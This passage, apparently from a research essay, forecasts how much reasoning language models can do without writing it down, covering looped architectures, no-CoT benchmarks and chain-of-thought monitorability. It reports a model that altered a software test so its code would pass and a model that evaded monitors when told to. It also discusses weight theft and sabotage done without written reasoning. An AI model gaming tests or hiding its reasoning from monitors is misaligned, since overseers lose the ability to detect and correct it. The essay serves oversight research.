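The multiplication rule assumes that a model's unreadable computation starts over with each token. That holds if each loop stores its own set of values, as it normally does in a looped model. The first loop of a new token can then read only what the first loop of earlier tokens stored, so nothing computed in a late loop can reach an early one.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a study of looped coding models, points out that storage for the repeated block grows in proportion to the number of loops, which can make such models impractical on small devices. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could work with a fixed number of memory slots, with later loops overwriting what earlier ones stored. With only four slots, its score on a conversation benchmark did not fall.

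Sharing memory in this way opens a path from late loops back to early ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots:

1. On the first token, loop 6 overwrites the values that loop 1 stored.
2. On the second token, loop 1 reads that slot and receives results from loop 6 of the first token.
3. The second token carries them through to its own loop 6, which stores them in the same slot for the third token.

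Each token adds five loops to the chain, so after 100 tokens a result could have passed through about 500 loops, though no single token ran more than ten. With 32 loops and four slots, as in Huginn, each token would add 28 loops, or 112 layers. The model could do this even if it output only dots. Korbak and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer can pass information from later layers to earlier ones only by writing it down, but this limit would not apply to such a model.

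This may not happen in practice. The path exists only when the model processes tokens one after another, as it does when it writes a reply. Software usually runs all the tokens of a prompt through one loop before starting the next, so filler that the tester puts in the prompt would add nothing to the chain, while filler that the model writes itself could. A model also has to learn to use the path, and Geiping and colleagues introduced the sharing only after training. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing memory between its two loops, found that the model did worse, and released the version with separate memory.

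Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra stores its values. Pachocki didn't specify in his statement whether he counted depth for one token or for a whole reply, and the two could differ enormously for a model with shared memory. The calculation test can't settle how Astra stores its values either, because it put all the operations in the prompt and would reveal shared memory only if OpenAI's software processes prompts in pieces.

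Geiping and colleagues tried another change with a similar effect, starting each token from the last state of the previous token instead of from a random state. Huginn then needed one or two fewer loops per token to settle on a prediction. The saving is small, but the change links the loops of successive tokens into one chain, much as Coconut does.

### Fitting looped models separately

Fitting one trend line to Astra, GPT-4, Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro treats what may be a one-time change in design as part of the yearly trend. Leaving Astra out ignores a design that the best future models may well share. A forecaster can avoid both problems by keeping separate trend lines for models that reuse their layers and models that don't.

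The first line covers models that are known or presumed to be ordinary transformers. The three closed models in Greenblatt's series are only presumed to be, because their developers haven't published their designs, and the forecast should state this. The best fit to those three rises by 0.88 a year in log-odds and reaches 0.76, or 68%, in September 2026.

The second line covers looped models. At first there will be too few of them to estimate a separate slope, so the forecaster can borrow the slope of the ordinary line and estimate only the size of the step between the two:

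log-odds = a + bt + d

Here a and b come from the ordinary line, t is the time in years, and d is the step, which is zero for ordinary models. Suppose a tester ran Greenblatt's questions on Astra and it scored 90%. That is 2.20 in log-odds, so d would be 2.20 − 0.76 = 1.44. The forecasts for September 2027 would be:

| Design | Log-odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.76 + 0.88 = 1.64 | 84% |
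| Looped | 0.76 + 0.88 + 1.44 = 3.08 | 96% |

The step in this example includes everything that set Astra apart from the ordinary trend, including any unusual improvement in pretraining, so it does not measure the effect of looping alone. It is also small compared with the uncertainty in the ordinary line, whose forecast for September 2027 ranges from 67% to the practical ceiling of about 97% depending on which one model is left out. Two-hop questions are becoming too easy to show the effect of looping. Three-hop and four-hop questions, on which older models were near chance, would show it better.

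Each point on the looped line needs a note of which layers repeat, how many times, and whether the loops share memory. If the developer hasn't disclosed this, the forecaster should state an assumption. For Astra, a reasonable assumption is twice GPT-4's depth with separate memory, the most that Pachocki's statement allows if he was counting a whole reply. A forecaster who believes the loops share memory should not give an upper limit on chain length.

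Testers can use open models to measure how much each loop helps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varies the number of loops in Ouro, which the paper's researchers believe is the only open model family with strong reasoning that allows this. A tester could do the same with multi-hop questions and plot latent composability against the number of loops. Wherever accuracy rises, the method in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) could show whether the bridge entity is responsible. It trains a separate classifier for each loop and layer to detect bridge entities in a model's internal states.

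A looped model running a single loop is a poor stand-in for an ordinary one. Under strict scoring, Huginn solved none of a set of school mathematics problems with one loop, because it had never learned to work that way. Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that always ran its block once. It solved 1.8% of the problems, while Huginn with 32 loops solved 9.0% after the same amount of training text. This comparison is fairer, though Huginn did far more computation and both models could write out their steps. For a projection, the best comparison is an ordinary model with the same depth and a similar amount of training computation.

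When a developer does not disclose whether a model reuses its layers, the forecaster should calculate both forecasts and report the full range, from the low end of the ordinary line's range to the high end of the looped line's. An average of the two would be wrong for either design. For September 2027, the two-hop range would still be 67% to 97%, because the ordinary line already reaches the ceiling, but the range would be wider for longer chains. If an ordinary model would manage three hops, a looped one with twice the depth might manage up to six, so the forecast should be three to six hops until the developer publishes the design or someone tests the model.

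## Using the projection to judge how much reasoning can go unwritten

While a model works, a second AI system can read its chain of thought and block or flag anything suspicious. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that wrote that it meant to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that its code would pass. A monitor can catch this only if the model writes such things down. The trend in no-CoT scores is evidence about how long models will need to write out this kind of reasoning.

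### Why hard reasoning has had to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue that people can oversee difficult reasoning because a transformer cannot do it without writing. Their argument has four premises:

1. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token in the next pass.
2. One pass has a fixed number of layers, so it has room for only so many dependent steps.
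3. The most serious harms take more dependent steps than that. An example is a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers without anyone noticing.
4. Models write their working in language that people understand.

If all four premises hold, a model can't plan such a harm without leaving part of its reasoning in readable text. Korbak and colleagues accept that the readable part might look harmless. They think the third premise is likely to hold for many severe risks but call it an open question. They base the fourth on pretraining, which gives models a strong habit of using words as people do.

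Better recall scores weaken the third premise, which compares the length of a harmful task with what fits into one pass. As models do more in each pass, fewer tasks are too long to fit. Better scores don't affect the first premise, because no test result changes the direction in which information flows through a transformer. They also don't affect whether people can read what a model writes.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the protection shrinks. If a task has m dependent steps and a model can do n of them per pass, it needs ⌈m/n⌉ passes and has to write at least ⌈m/n⌉ − 1 intermediate results. For an invented task of 40 steps:

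| Steps per pass | Passes needed | Results the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 |

Going from two steps per pass to five removes 12 of the 19 results the model must write, long before it can do the whole task without writing anything. These counts are minimums, and today's models usually write much more. But a required result may be as bare as the "86" in the Tesla question, which would give a monitor very little information.

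Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. The fudged test is probably an example, since changing a test takes little reasoning. Monitors can still catch a lot by reading this reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues say that training that rewards shorter reasoning, or a model's awareness of the monitor, might override the propensity. Once a model learns to do a task in one pass, it no longer needs to write down its reasoning for that task, so a harmless-looking chain of thought there is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

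### Do chained facts resemble a plan?

The recall trend is useful to an overseer only if joining unrelated facts resembles something a model would do while planning harm. A reader questioned the resemblance in a comment on Greenblatt's January 2026 post, asking when a model that wanted to sabotage AI research, for example, would need to combine facts it had never seen together in training.

Greenblatt agreed that models had been strikingly bad at chaining facts and that this might reflect a wider weakness within a single forward pass, but said it wasn't clear what level of chaining would correspond to effective scheming. He expected a misaligned model's best opportunities to come when the relevant information was not in its prompt and it had to rely on recall. But he thought the facts it needed would be much more closely associated than gold and Sally Field are.

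Recall tests seem to make chaining facts harder than it would be in practice. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used more familiar facts, and a model reasoning about software or office routines would mostly be using material that many documents discuss together.

An overseer cares whether the model reached a conclusion without writing anything, and a model can do that by recalling a memorized association as well as by looking up two facts. So the unfiltered score is more relevant for familiar kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-4o, it was about three times the filtered score. The filtered score matters more for plans that nobody has written about.

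In other ways the recall questions are easier than planning. Each hop has one right answer, and the question gives the order of the hops. A planner has to decide what to look up, compare several options and drop the bad ones, and hop counts don't measure that. Mathematics problems come closer to planning because the solver has to find an approach, and Astra's no-CoT time horizon on them grew very quickly in 2026. Recall scores can therefore overstate or understate how well a model reasons in general without writing out its steps, so a forecaster shouldn't use a hop count to infer what kind of plan a model can make.

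### Sums, chains and tables

Greenblatt's other tests help to show what the recall scores measure. All the results below are for Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately.

| Task | Where the facts are | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | Weights | 85.7% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that number | Weights | 7.3% |
| Chain two facts | Weights | Below 31% |
| Chain four facts | Weights | At or near chance |
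| Chain two or three facts | Tables in the prompt | 100% |
| Chain four facts | Tables in the prompt | Over 75% |

Opus 4.5 made three dependent steps without an error when the facts were in the prompt. A forecaster who took recall as the limit would have predicted that it could rarely manage two.

This matters because an AI agent usually has a lot of text in front of it, including its instructions, files and the output of its tools. It doesn't have to write down an intermediate result that a document already contains. The scores with tables are the better guide if an agent can find what it needs in a company's files, and the recall scores are better if it has to act on what it remembers, as Greenblatt expects in the most dangerous situations. But the tables test only exact matching, since the model had to find a given entry and read off what stood beside it, which takes no judgment.

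Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding several recalled facts than at chaining the same number, since the lookups in a sum can run in parallel. Even when Gemini 3 Pro got a sum wrong, it was often close. With six facts and a typical total of 288, it came within 10 of the right answer 75% of the time. Its wrong answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left out one of the numbers.

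Naming an element requires an exact answer, but a roughly right one is good enough for many decisions. Someone deciding whether a risk is worth taking weighs several considerations at once, and small errors in each seldom change the choice. Without writing out its reasoning, a model might be able to do this weighing well before it can follow a long chain of facts, and a projection fitted only to chains would miss that ability. A tester using no-CoT scores for oversight should therefore run all three kinds of question and fit a separate line to each.

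### What a model can do and what it does

Forcing a model to answer immediately gives a lower bound on how much reasoning it can do without writing it out. The prompt may not bring out the model's full ability, as the large effect of worked examples and repeats shows. The scoring is also strict. When a question asked for a film, the model had to begin with the title, and an opening such as "The winner in 1974 was" would have counted as wrong, apart from a few stock phrases that Greenblatt stripped out. In normal use, a model can often write harmless words before its answer and compute while writing them. Developers could also train a model to do more per pass, and tests of the released version would not show this.

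The bound holds only if the tester has ruled out lucky guesses, memorized answers and hidden reasoning, since all three inflate the score. After those checks, a high score shows that the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning for that kind of task, but a low score doesn't show that it does.

Neither result shows what the model does when nobody restricts it. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of tasks with CoT and 85% without, and when unrestricted it writes out its reasoning on nearly all of them. It needs to do so on only a few. If it solved only 10% without CoT, it would need the written reasoning for most of them, and a monitor would have much better grounds for trusting what it reads.

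Korbak and colleagues also propose altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model probably didn't rely on the text to reach its answer, and the text is closer to an explanation after the fact. They add that nobody knows how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far has come from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their habit of doing so. Until that is known, a monitor's good record in 2025 is a poor guide to how well it will work on models that can do more reasoning in a single pass.

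### How monitorability stood at the end of 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

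The finding is easy to believe because OpenAI was reporting a weakness in its own flagship product on release day. The company also found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference relies on Korbak and colleagues' argument, since it assumes that Astra still has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard. It will become less reassuring as no-CoT ability improves, because more tasks will need little written reasoning.

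OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

flags = incidents × share of incidents caught

Sol would get 80 flags if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80%. Astra would get 40 if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught the same share, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 40%. Monitors can flag actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI ran other alignment tests that favored Astra, so a real improvement is plausible. But a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behavior when monitorability has fallen too.

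A better monitor could make up for some of the loss. OpenAI calls monitorability two-sided because it depends on the monitor as well as the agent. But a better monitor only helps when the evidence is in the text and hard to spot, not when the model never wrote it down.

The dispute over Astra is partly between co-authors. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki helped write the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asks developers to measure and report monitorability. Greenblatt, one of Astra's sharpest critics, also helped write that paper. Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. In November, he and other OpenAI researchers called no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability and described monitorability as a core part of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train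 or use.

For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and concluded that it currently rests on properties that models merely happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text. They rated chain of thought as the most informative signal for monitors, and judged methods for reading a model's internal states too immature to replace it. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in unreadable internal states will become dominant. In a post giving a personal view of the report, Taylor (2026) called present oversight decent but thought that conditions might be unusually easy compared with what is coming.

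In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. They also mention recent incidents in which AI systems did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing. OpenAI's finding comes from its own tests of one model, Astra. The decline is much harder to dismiss as peculiar to Astra now that an outside body that tests many developers' models has also found it.

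### Does hard reasoning still need text?

Someone who trusts the necessity argument can point out that even Astra, which had the best results on long chains, usually failed a chain of five facts. A model that managed five steps per pass would still have to write down at least 39 intermediate results to work through a plan with 200 dependent steps. Stealing weights or sabotaging a research program without detection would surely take long planning, and no published test comes close to showing that a model can do that much planning in one pass.

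The recent pace of progress could support the view that models' need to write out their reasoning is shrinking fast. Between May 2025 and September 2026, the best models went from near chance on three hops to completing at least one four-hop chain more than half the time. Some harms may also need hardly any planning. Korbak and colleagues expect this to become more common as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work, because an agent with broad permissions can do serious damage in a single step.

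The two sides mostly disagree about the minimum number of steps a model would need to cause serious harm, counting only steps it can't skip or do in parallel. Nobody has measured this number. Testers could get closer to an estimate by running their existing tests of dangerous abilities without written reasoning, then with a small amount, and recording how much a model needs to succeed. Korbak and colleagues recommend testing unwritten reasoning on agentic tasks as well as on question answering, which would provide some of this evidence.

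On current evidence, models can already solve many problems that take a skilled person a few minutes, and some that take half an hour, without writing out their reasoning. They still seem to need written reasoning for projects that take days. Developers can still rely on that need for long projects, but they should set a date when the assumption expires, because the length of problem that models can solve without written reasoning grew a lot within 2026.

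### What to track, and when to change course

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish monitorability results in system cards and to use them in decisions about training and release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends publication as an industry norm and advises against training models to make their reasoning look nice. Outsiders can run some of the tests themselves because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite and scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

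Monitorability scores describe the current model. No-CoT scores, depth and architecture give some warning about the next one.

| Measurement | What the developer should publish | Change that should alter a decision |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT scores | Accuracy by number of steps, for recalled facts, sums and facts in the prompt | The top of the forecast range reaches a task that a safety case treats as impossible without CoT |
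| Opaque serial depth | One figure per readable token and one per whole reply, always by the same method | Depth doubles, or starts to grow with the length of the reply |
| Architecture | Whether layers repeat, how often, and whether unreadable states pass between tokens | Any of these changes |
| Monitorability | Scores on fixed tests with a fixed monitor | A fall larger than the noise between two runs |

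Most changes in a forecast should not change what a developer does. If a new model shifts the two-hop forecast from 68% to 75%, the forecast is still well inside the range of 51% to 91%. A developer should act when the top of the range crosses a threshold that a safety case depends on. The top matters more than the best estimate because trusting written reasoning for too long is worse than giving up on it too soon.

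In January 2026, a developer might have argued that its models were safe to deploy until September because they couldn't chain three facts without writing out their reasoning. The three-hop forecasts for September ran from 10% to 92%. The forecaster couldn't have known which was right, but the highest was reason enough to drop the argument.

An argument that relies on much longer chains needs direct tests of those chains, because accuracy on two and three hops is a poor guide to accuracy on six. Testers should include chains longer than any current model can follow and treat the first score clearly above guessing as a warning. Three-hop accuracy rose from barely above chance to a third in six months, so waiting for 50% accuracy could leave no time to respond.

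Small gains in accuracy matter even when accuracy is already high. Suppose an agent has to make ten separate two-hop judgments without writing out its reasoning, and a single mistake would expose it. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.6% at 60% accuracy, 35% at 90% and 74% at 97%. Going from 90% to 97% therefore roughly doubles its chance of success.

A new architecture needs new measurements before anyone relies on the old projection. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might then decide against the design, or release the model and explain the decision in its system card. If monitorability drops during training, they suggest returning to an earlier version of the model, though they would accept a small drop if it came with a dramatic gain in alignment. A developer that can't take any of these steps could still limit what the model may do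 without human approval.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, developers who sign must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The EU's AI Office could ask for the same kind of estimate about unwritten reasoning. Signatories also commit to lighter tests at set points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. A no-CoT test would work well here, because 300 questions with replies of at most 20 tokens produce no more than 6,000 tokens of output. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier and considering what it means for the office, and they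 recommended a foresight unit. Such a unit could keep the trend lines up to date.

Disclosure alone won't determine what developers build. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny, but a company that keeps its models readable while its rivals don't may fall behind. Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep its models readable, weighed against the benefit to society. The training computation that looping saves is a rough measure of one part of that loss. If the total is small, voluntary agreements between companies might be enough. If it is large, Delaney and colleagues expect that domestic rules or international agreements may be necessary, and they want governments to start building the means to verify compliance now.
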